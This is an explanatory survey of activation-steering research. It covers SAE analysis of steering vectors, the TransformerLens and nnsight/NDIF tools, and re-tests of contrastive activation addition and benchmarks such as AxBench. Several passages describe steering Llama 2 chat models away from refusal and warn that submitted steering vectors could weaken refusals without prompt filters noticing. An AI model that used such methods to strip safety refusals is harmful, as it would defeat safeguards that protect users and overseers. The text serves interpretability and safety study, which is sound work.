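### Taking a steering vector apart

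SAEs can also help explain what an existing steering vector contains. Each activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, so a difference in means can be written as

v = W_dec(f̄⁺ − f̄⁻) + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where f̄⁺ and f̄⁻ are the average feature values on the positive and negative examples, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors. The decoder's bias cancels out. The difference in a feature's average value is therefore its share of the steering vector.

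Suppose an honesty vector comes from prompts on which three features have these average values:

| Feature | Honest prompts | Dishonest prompts | Share of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful statements | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| First-person speech | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fiction | 0 | 4 | −4 |

This vector would make the model more truthful and also move it away from fiction. A researcher who wanted only the increase in truthfulness could add 4 times the fiction direction to cancel the move away from fiction. Vogel had no such tool and couldn't separate her "self-aware" vector from emotion.

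Putting the finished vector v through the encoder instead would cause two problems. Feature values can't be negative, so the −4 for fiction would disappear. The encoder's biases and thresholds also suit complete activations, and subtraction has removed everything the two groups had in common, so v is unlike the inputs the SAE was trained on.

Qwen-Scope's other method for finding features uses the same subtraction. The researcher runs positive and negative examples through the encoder, compares each feature's average value between the two sets, and steers with the features that differ most. The method still requires contrasting examples, but it leaves out the many small differences that a full difference in means would include.

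Lieberum and colleagues listed removing irrelevant features from steering vectors as an open problem in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues listed it again in 2025. One reason for caution is that the error term has no labels. If it carries part of the steering effect, a vector made only of labeled features will be weaker than the original.

### Base-model features in chat models

The early SAEs are mostly for base models, while steering experiments usually need a chat model. Lieberum's team tested whether this matters by having the 9B chat model write 1,024 answers and replacing its activations with SAE reconstructions. The base-model SAEs raised the model's prediction error only slightly more than SAEs made for the chat model did. They looked somewhat worse on reconstruction error.

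The team suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. A researcher may still need a feature that matters little for the average word, such as one that is active only when the model refuses a request.

He and colleagues got a similar result for Llama. Replacing the activations after one middle layer with SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. They warned against concluding that the SAE suited the chat model better, since chat data may be less sensitive to small errors. The last layer was the only one where the SAEs did not transfer well.

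Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 chat SAEs reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. In Qwen-Scope, the SAEs for six of the seven models were trained on base versions.

### Labels written by machine

Thirty million features are too many for people to label, so language models write the labels. Llama Scope gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a feature fired most strongly and had it describe what they had in common and rate how clear the pattern was. The paper tested 768 features this way and checked some by hand. About 10% had no discernible pattern.

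Feature labels can vary with the model that writes them. Neuronpedia displays three labels for feature 2878 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, each written by a different model. One describes the feature as code or structured formatting, another as the tokens before numbers and abbreviations, and the third as numbers and separators. None of these labels has a score. For a feature in the 9B chat model, however, all three labels on Neuronpedia mention the word "parameter".

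McDougall's team used a stricter test, in which a language model writes a label for a feature, then uses it to predict which of several new passages activate that feature. Features that fire rarely tended to score higher. But if the claim in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) holds, a high score may not mean much by itself, because a transformer with random weights has learned nothing for a label to describe.

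A label based on passages where a feature fires describes what activates the feature, not what the model will write when the feature is added. To find that out, a researcher has to steer with the feature and read or score the answers.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* shows how much the model's predictions worsen when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at layer 12. Cross-entropy rises from 2.94 to 3.05, so perplexity goes from about 18.9 to 21.1, a noticeable increase of 12%. The page still scores the reconstruction 0.99 out of 1, because the score is relative to removing the activations altogether, which raises the cross-entropy to 12.44.

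Adding a steering vector avoids this loss because it keeps the original activation. The loss matters when a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction or treats the list of active features as a full account of what the model is computing.

Reconstruction is also worse on some kinds of text. Of the collections Lieberum's team tested, multilingual European Parliament proceedings had the largest loss, probably because the training text was mostly English. Llama Scope's SAEs, which He's team trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, had a 12% higher error near the end of 8,192-token documents.

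### Research on the same few models

Researchers tend to choose models for which SAEs already exist. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests machine-written labels on three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It deliberately uses the same public SAEs as practitioners. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists only Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

Sharing one set of SAEs makes results easier to compare and saves each team from training its own, but a flaw in that set can affect many studies at once. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 partly because it fixes flaws found in the first release. By then, researchers had been using those SAEs for more than a year.

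Software support also influences the choice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAELens to load Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, but that version of the library could not load transcoders, so the researchers picked the Gemma files by hand. They wrote that they knew of no public transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues had described a full set in the Llama Scope paper in 2024, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used that set in 2026.

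## Larger and newer models: nnsight, shared GPUs and TransformerLens 3.0, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who wanted to steer a newly released model with TransformerLens usually had to wait, because the library ran every model through its own implementation of a transformer. A contributor first had to rebuild the new architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers and their parts) inside the library, convert the weights and compare the results with the original. Gemma 2, for example, rescales both the input and the output of every attention and MLP block, while GPT-2 rescales only the input. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes this work as the biggest problem with versions 1 and 2. Support for new models fell behind, and requests for specific ones accumulated.

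The rebuilt copy could also contain errors. A wrong constant in a normalisation step might change every activation a researcher recorded while leaving the generated text readable. A steering vector made from the faulty copy could then behave differently in the original model.

### TransformerBridge

Jonah Larson, a software engineer who became TransformerLens's main maintainer in February 2026, announced version 3.0 on 17 April. Its new loading method, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face version of a model and attaches the library's hook points to it. Each architecture needs an adapter, which is code that specifies which parts of the Hugging Face model are the embedding, the attention blocks, the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Models with the same architecture share an adapter, so support for 48 architectures covers about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model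 families.

The 9,000 figure is the number of models that should load. The project tests its adapters by comparing their output with Hugging Face's and publishes a list of the models that have passed the full check. Larson describes the support for Mamba, a family of models without attention, as a rough proof of concept.

For the "Love" minus "Hate" experiment on GPT-2-XL, only the first lines change:

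```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2-xl")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
name = "blocks.6.hook_in"     # formerly blocks.6.hook_resid_pre
```

The old hook name still works, and `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` behave as before. Code that loads models through HookedTransformer runs throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page says the next major version will remove that class.

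The bridge launched without the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs. Larson planned to restore it, and to provide tested instructions for loading quantised models, within about three months. Without splitting or quantisation, a 24 GB card can hold at most 12 billion parameters at 16 bits, and fewer once the key-value cache uses some of the memory.

### What compatibility mode does to the weights

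HookedTransformer altered a model's weights while loading them, which left the predictions unchanged and made the activations easier to analyse. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights, which the TransformerLens migration guide calls the biggest change in behaviour. `enable_compatibility_mode()` applies the old alterations.

By default it makes four of them. The first concerns layer normalisation, which rescales each block's input to n and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. The next matrix W can absorb both:

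W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. The second alteration centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the numbers in each token's vector average zero. The third centres the final token scores in the same way, and the fourth moves a constant inside the attention block to the block's output.

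Only the second changes the residual stream, so only it matters for steering. Suppose a steering vector from the original model is (3, 1, 2). Its average is 2, so the centred model gives (1, −1, 0) instead. Both vectors have the same effect on GPT-2, because its layer normalisation subtracts the average. But their lengths are 3.74 and 1.41, so if a researcher scales each to length one, the centred vector steers about 2.6 times as strongly at the same coefficient. The gap is likely to be much smaller in a real vector of 1,600 numbers, but anyone who repeats an old GPT-2 experiment should use the old setting. Llama and Gemma use a normalisation that doesn't subtract the average, so centring their streams would change their predictions.

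### Paying for maintenance

Small donations partly funded the new version. Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, used Manifund, a project-funding website, to request $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let Meyer maintain the library for the rest of 2025. Neel Nanda, who had suggested the application, funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit.

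One supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta and the evaluation group METR. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year and that a test version covered 90% of uses. He then had to step back, and Larson, a former colleague he had introduced to the project, finished the release. Larson is also building a tool that has Claude draft new adapters, which would reduce the work each new architecture requires.

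### How nnsight runs an experiment

The developers of nnsight avoided the problem of reimplementation from the start. Their library wraps any PyTorch network as it is. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it separates the experiment from the computer that runs the model. In current code, a steering experiment looks like this:

```
from nnsight import TransformersModel

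model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace("I went up to my friend and said", remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[13]
    layer.output[:] = layer.output + alpha * v
    scores = model.output.logits.save()
```

When the user creates the model, nnsight loads the shape of each weight matrix but not its values. A laptop can therefore prepare an experiment on a model far too large for it to run.

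In the paper's design, the lines inside the `with` block don't run immediately. `layer.output` returns a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet, and nnsight records each operation on it as a node in what the paper calls an intervention graph. A getter copies a value from the model into this graph, here the output of layer 13, and a setter puts a value back, here the sum of that output and the scaled steering vector. The combined graph of the model and the interventions can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same forward pass.

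When the block ends, nnsight runs the experiment. Locally, it attaches PyTorch hooks at the points the user specified, runs the model and removes the hooks. With `remote=True`, it converts the graph to text and sends it to a server, which carries out the same steps on a model it has already loaded. The server returns only the values the user marked with `.save()`.

Including the subtraction and averaging in the experiment can reduce data transfer, because the server then has to return only one steering vector per layer. With 1,000 prompts, that is a thousandth of the data in the last-token activations.

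The documentation for nnsight 0.8.4 describes code that works with the actual values once the model reaches each layer. Users must write their operations in the order the model performs them. To collect values during generation, they loop over the generated tokens for a fixed number of steps, because code after an open-ended loop may not run.

nnsight leaves each model as it is, including the names of its parts. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`, so code written for one fails on the other. Dumas's *nnterp* is an add-on that gives the parts standard names without reimplementing the model.

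### One copy of the model for many users

Better software doesn't make a large model fit on a small GPU. Llama-3.1-405B needs 810 GB for its weights at 16 bits, or eleven 80 GB GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Stronger open-weight models were available, so they suspected that hardware and engineering were part of the reason. *NDIF*, a later conference abstract, reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier models. It also cites 184 papers, apparently the same ones, so it adds no separate evidence about more recent research.

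The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the server that runs remote nnsight experiments. Researchers at Northeastern University built it with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps one copy of each hosted model in memory and sends everyone's experiments to it, whereas traditional computing centres assign each user a machine on which to load a model.

Users can safely share a copy of a model only if they can't interfere with one another. NDIF accepts a fixed list of operations and doesn't let users change the weights, although they can simulate this within their own run. Garcon, the Anthropic tool on which Nanda modelled TransformerLens, lets users run any code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

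The largest models are split across many GPUs, each holding part of the weights. When a user changes an activation that is also split across GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies the change to the whole vector and divides it up again, so the user writes the same code as for a model on one GPU.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric* page, the service runs on Nvidia H200 and A40 cards at the University of Illinois and is free for research and education. Users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. NDIF's *Get Started* page doesn't mention this requirement and says all models are open for public use, so researchers without a US affiliation should check whether they have access before planning a project around the service. Anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can run experiments through Workbench, a web application.

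NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models it calls DeepSeek-R1, a name also used for smaller models trained to imitate the original. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page lists Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the older GPT-J, and NDIF offers to load other models on request.

### How fast the shared service is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with their own machine, which had four Nvidia H100 cards. They measured how long it took to load each model and to run activation patching on 32 sentences. Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. OPT is an older family of models from Meta.

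| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 s | 0.32 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

According to the paper, remote execution saves time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This is true only if loading time is included, since patching alone took longer on NDIF at every model size. With Llama-3.1-70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds of loading but takes 0.38 seconds longer per batch, so the team's own machine would be faster overall after about 114 batches. A sweep over the model's 80 layers in two directions needs at least 160 batches, so it would finish sooner on that machine. NDIF is a convenience for someone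 who has four H100 cards, but most individuals couldn't run the 70B model without it.

On the same machine, patching speed differed little between libraries. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with nnsight, TransformerLens, baukit and pyvene, another intervention library. Loading the model took 20.6 seconds with TransformerLens, which then converted weights to its own format, and 4.5 to 6.0 seconds with the others.

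The team also compared NDIF with Petals, in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary runs, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send activations to the user's computer for editing and back.

In another test, up to 100 simulated users sent requests at once to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on one 48 GB GPU. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users because NDIF handled the requests one at a time. Each request was a single forward pass over at most 24 short words. A steered answer of 200 tokens needs about 200 forward passes, so a queue of steering experiments would move much more slowly. The developers planned to batch requests from several users.

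### Refusal steering at three sizes of Llama 2

Access to larger models helps only if steering works in them, and the first paper on contrastive activation addition (CAA) covered models only up to 13 billion parameters. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) repeated the method on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. A 2025 conference workshop for newcomers to machine learning accepted the paper.

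They took the refusal questions from the original CAA experiments, averaged the differences at each layer and rescaled the result to the average length of the individual differences. This makes the vector longer than a plain difference in means. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a length of 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has a length of 3. They added or subtracted the vector at every token position, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

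The largest change shrank as the models grew. The team fitted a curve in which y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

With x in billions, the curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models, and the curve stays at 0.08 for anything larger. This is too little evidence to call the curve a scaling law, because the formula has three adjustable constants and the team had only three model sizes. The curve could pass through almost any three values that fell and then levelled off.

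Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model does more computation after the vector is added, which overwhelms its effect. The vector may also have been too weak for the larger models, which have wider residual streams and more layers. A sweep over coefficients would help separate the two explanations. The team lists stronger vectors and steering at several layers among the next experiments to run.

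Other results agree better with earlier work. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model. In the 7B model this is around layer 13, where Rimsky and colleagues had also found the strongest response. At every size, steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it. The team attributes this to safety training having already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for an increase.

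Testing refusal alone is not enough to show how steering in general changes with model size. In the original experiments on the 7B model, steering changed AI coordination far more than sycophancy, and behaviours that differ this much within one model may also follow different trends across sizes. Refusal is also unusual because Meta trained it deliberately and, by the team's own account, close to its limit. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that other topics might give different results. The test also used only answer letters, which had been a poor guide to written answers for sycophancy. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a coefficient chosen on a 7B model will work on a 70B one.

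### After Llama-2-7B-chat

The SAE papers of 2025 and 2026 mentioned earlier, such as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma and Qwen models instead of Llama-2-7B-chat. Because these papers depend on published SAEs, they don't show how often researchers who use only contrast pairs still choose Llama 2.

Moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B doesn't require a bigger GPU. Both models have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The newer model's weights take up about 16 GB at 16 bits, 2 GB more than the older model's. But its key-value cache needs only a quarter as much memory per token, because groups of attention heads share their stored vectors. A researcher still has to make new steering vectors and repeat the layer sweep.

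### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models, including the original DeepSeek-R1, are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring experts process the token. The layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream, so hooks on the stream work as before. TransformerBridge includes adapters for Mixtral and DeepSeek models.

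Memory is the first complication. Mixtral 8x7B uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, but the GPU has to hold all of its roughly 47 billion because the next token may need different experts. The weights take up 94 GB at 16 bits. Even at 4 bits they take up 23.5 GB, which nearly fills a 24 GB card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and would need about 1.3 TB at 16 bits.

The steering vector can also change which experts process a token. If W_r is the router's weight matrix, and the normalisation before it is left out, the scores after steering are

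W_r(h + αv) = W_r h + αW_r v

Suppose the router sends each token to the expert with the highest score, and the top two experts score 2.0 and 1.8. For each unit of the coefficient α, the steering vector lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3. At α = 0.4, the scores are 1.96 and 1.92, so the first expert still processes the token. At α = 0.6, they are 1.94 and 1.98, so the second expert processes it instead. Because a small increase in α can change which expert is used, the useful range of coefficients may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. How often this happens depends on how close the scores are.

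Experiments inside the experts are harder still, because a hook on an expert records activations only for the tokens that the router sends there, rather than for every token as in an ordinary MLP. The two prompts of a contrast pair may go to different experts, which leaves no pair of activations from the same expert to subtract. Researchers can avoid this by working on the residual stream, but then they can't tell which expert contributed to the vector.

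### Closed models

None of these tools works on the closed models that most people use. nnsight and NDIF need the weights on a computer that runs their software, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation. An outside researcher who tests a steering method on an open-weight model can argue that it would carry over to a closed one, but can't test whether it does.

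Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for the companies to offer such access without releasing their weights, since their own system already keeps users away from the parameters. They encourage companies to adopt it, but also warn that greater access could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. A company that accepted steering vectors from the public would have to consider vectors that weaken refusals, and a filter that checks only the user's prompt would not detect them.

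## What re-testing found about the easy designs, 2024 to 2026

Thanks to these tools, one experimental design was routine by 2024. A researcher collected contrast pairs, turned them into a single vector, ran a layer sweep on one chat model and scored short answers to single questions. The score was either the probability of an answer letter or a grade from another language model, called an LLM judge. Libraries and published code handled most of this, so much of the remaining effort went into writing the contrast pairs. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated that step too.

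### A vector from a trait description

The persona vectors method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and a list of questions. For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the chat model to please the user and another to put accuracy first. The chat model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A program then averages the activations over the answer tokens for each kind of prompt and subtracts one average from the other.

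The resulting vector is still a difference in means, but it comes from whole answers instead of answer letters. It can also be used to measure a trait without steering. The researcher averages the activations over a new answer and calculates how far that average extends along the vector. Later researchers made ten such vectors, two for each dimension of the Big Five personality model, and combined them.

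The method is simple enough for a student's course project. One student made a sycophancy vector for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added it at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2, which raised an LLM judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100 on 20 test questions. The student then trained the model to answer correctly while keeping the judge's score low. In two training runs, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points, but the activations moved slightly further along the vector, which was supposed to measure the same trait.

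### Inputs that move the wrong way

The first large re-test was of contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method Rimsky and colleagues had tried on seven behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat, using a 40 GB A100. They made the vectors from 40% of each dataset, chose the layer on another 10% and tested on the remaining 50%.

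For each test question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer letter:

m = logit(c⁺) − logit(c⁻)

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, c⁺ is the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour, and c⁻ is the other letter. They measured m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

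Earlier papers had reported averages over all questions, which can hide failures. If 55 questions out of 100 have a slope of 2 and the other 45 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, and the vector seems to work. Tan and colleagues found that in several datasets steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on almost half the questions. Even in the datasets where steering worked best, the effect varied a lot from question to question.

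Part of the variation came from the answer letters. The original CAA experiments shuffled the options to cancel the difference between A and B. Tan's team shuffled them too, but the vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter. Shuffling balances the average over the dataset, but each question has only one order. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through the behaviour and also pushes the model towards B by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. The average slope is 1, even though steering lowers m on half the questions.

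The preferred letter was B for a corrigibility dataset and A for one about whether the model knows it is a language model. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Tan and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for a model that prefers B don't help, because they correct the preference but not how steering changes it.

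The team also tested whether a vector keeps working when the prompt changes. In two of their four tests, they made the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it where the user's message asked for more or less of the behaviour. In the other two, they made it under a system prompt that asked for more or less of the behaviour and applied it where the user's message asked for the opposite. Datasets that steered well when the vector was made and applied with ordinary prompts usually steered well after a change too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean the same order). On average the effect was weaker after the change, especially in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer slightly better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because users often want a vector to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

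Datasets that worked in one model also tended to work in the other (correlation 0.77), so success depends heavily on the choice of behaviour and questions. However, the team tested only multiple-choice questions, and the original experiments had already shown that results on these can differ from results on written answers.

### Which vectors turn out to be reliable

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for ways to predict whether a vector would work before steering with it. He used 36 datasets of the same kind, again with Llama-2-7B-chat. He found that a vector was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to the vector, as measured by cosine similarity. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector.

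Measuring how well the differences agree adds information that their average lacks. For example, (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), and so do (4, 16) and (4, −16). In the first case, each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the average, so the average summarises something the pairs have in common. In the second, the similarity is only 0.24, so the average describes neither pair well.

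This may explain why, across the 50 behaviours tested in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the size of the difference between positive and negative activations did not predict how strongly steered answers expressed the trait. The paper concludes that researchers can't rely on easily computed vector statistics to choose a coefficient in advance. Braun's cosine similarities, also easy to compute, predict how consistently a vector works but not which coefficient to use.

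Braun also made vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector named "sycophancy" is therefore one of several that would work about as well, which matters when researchers interpret its direction.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the alternatives on a large scale. It used 500 concepts taken from the machine-written labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a commercial language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

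They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For every concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions, and a judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any part is zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets a zero.

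The team also tested whether a method could detect the concept in a passage. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains small edits to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | 0.676 | not tested |
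| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |

A language model wrote one prompt for each concept. Wu's team tried 14 strengths for every steering vector, chose the best on half the instructions and scored it on the other half. The prompts had no strength to tune, so steering had more chances to succeed, but it still scored far lower. The gap was wider in the larger model, where the prompts' score rose from about 0.7 to about 1.07 while the score for difference-in-means steering improved little or not at all.

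The difference in means was the best detector but a poor steering vector. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose an SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A direction that separates two sets of text may reflect anything that tends to occur with the concept, and adding the direction changes those things too.

Some of AxBench's design choices favoured prompting or put the vectors at a disadvantage. A chat model can easily include a topic when asked. Behaviours such as sycophancy may be different, since system prompts had beaten vectors on fewer than half of the behaviours tested in the 13B Llama 2 model. Wu and colleagues add that feature labels tend to describe individual words rather than abstract ideas, so bad labels account for part of the SAEs' low score. The positive and negative answers also came from different models, so a difference in means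 could pick up the models' writing styles along with the concept.

### Side effects on a common scale

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough later comparison. It tested 23 methods with 15 measures on the same two Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts from the same source, but one model wrote both answers in each pair to the same instruction, which removes the difference in writing style. Besides the concept score, it measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and how easily users could bypass the model's refusals.

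The scores below are for the 2B model and use scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR trains vectors for all layers, along with a gate that sets how strongly to steer each token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
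| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference in means raises the concept score only slightly and greatly reduces fluency. In other languages it raised the score by the same amount as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled. Judged only by how often the concept appeared, the vector would have seemed to transfer perfectly.

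A-PSR beats the prompt on the concept score and on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang's team averaged eleven kinds of damage with equal weight, no steering method achieved a stronger effect than the prompt without doing more damage. Steering may still suit someone who needs a very strong effect and can accept the damage, because a prompt has no setting that increases its strength.

The team found that some vectors slightly improved unrelated scores at low strengths, and that reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering only added noise, its direction wouldn't matter. The vectors therefore seem to include concepts besides the intended one, as Vogel had suspected of her "self-aware" vector.

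Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, because researchers had developed several of the trained methods there. This choice probably lowered the score for the difference in means. In AxBench, that method had scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the 2B model and only 0.178 at layer 20. A better layer would have narrowed the gap, though even 0.297 is less than half the prompt's score in that test.

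### What a random vector can rule out

Many steering experiments have no random-vector control, so they can't show whether the vector's direction mattered. Panickssery's first sycophancy tests had drawn the same objection. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much of the effect a random direction can produce. They used CAA to make an anti-sycophancy vector for layer 28 of Qwen3-14B.

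Two vectors of the same length can affect a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. To compare the vectors fairly, Luo's team adjusted each one's coefficient until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They set the coefficients without looking at the sycophancy scores, so they couldn't favour the vector they hoped would win.

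At equal doses, random vectors produced on average 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. None of 320 random vectors matched the full effect, so the CAA vector passed the usual test. That test is easier than it looks because random vectors are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Qwen3-14B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 1/√5120, or 0.014. Beating random vectors therefore doesn't show whether the CAA vector would beat directions that overlap with it.

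To examine those directions, the team also generated two kinds of vectors that can overlap with the original. Pooling all three kinds gives this picture:

| Cosine similarity with the CAA vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a similarity of 0.30 to the CAA vector has only 9% of its squared length along that vector, yet it produces nearly three quarters of the effect. The experiment shows that the general direction matters, since opposite vectors have opposite effects, but not that the CAA vector is the model's own direction for sycophancy. The table covers only one layer of one model, and the groups of vectors differ in more than their similarity to the CAA vector.

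Shuffling the labels, a seemingly stricter control, can produce vectors that closely resemble the original. The researcher reverses the sign of each pair's difference at random and averages again, which should leave no consistent concept. But if every pair gave the same difference d, any mixture of d and −d would still be a multiple of d, so after rescaling, the "random" vector would be the original or its exact opposite. More pairs wouldn't solve this. In Luo's data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 beat the original, enough for the original to miss the threshold the team had set in advance, and all four had a similarity above 0.80 with it. Failing this control is therefore weaker evidence against a vector than it seems.

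### Less agreement or more accuracy

A vector against sycophancy could appear to work by making the model contradict everyone. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts. For each fact, one user stated a wrong answer and another stated the right one. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each in two ways, giving four results. In all four, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that it made the model oppose users in general. Most sycophancy tests include only users who are wrong, so they would have counted all four results as successes.

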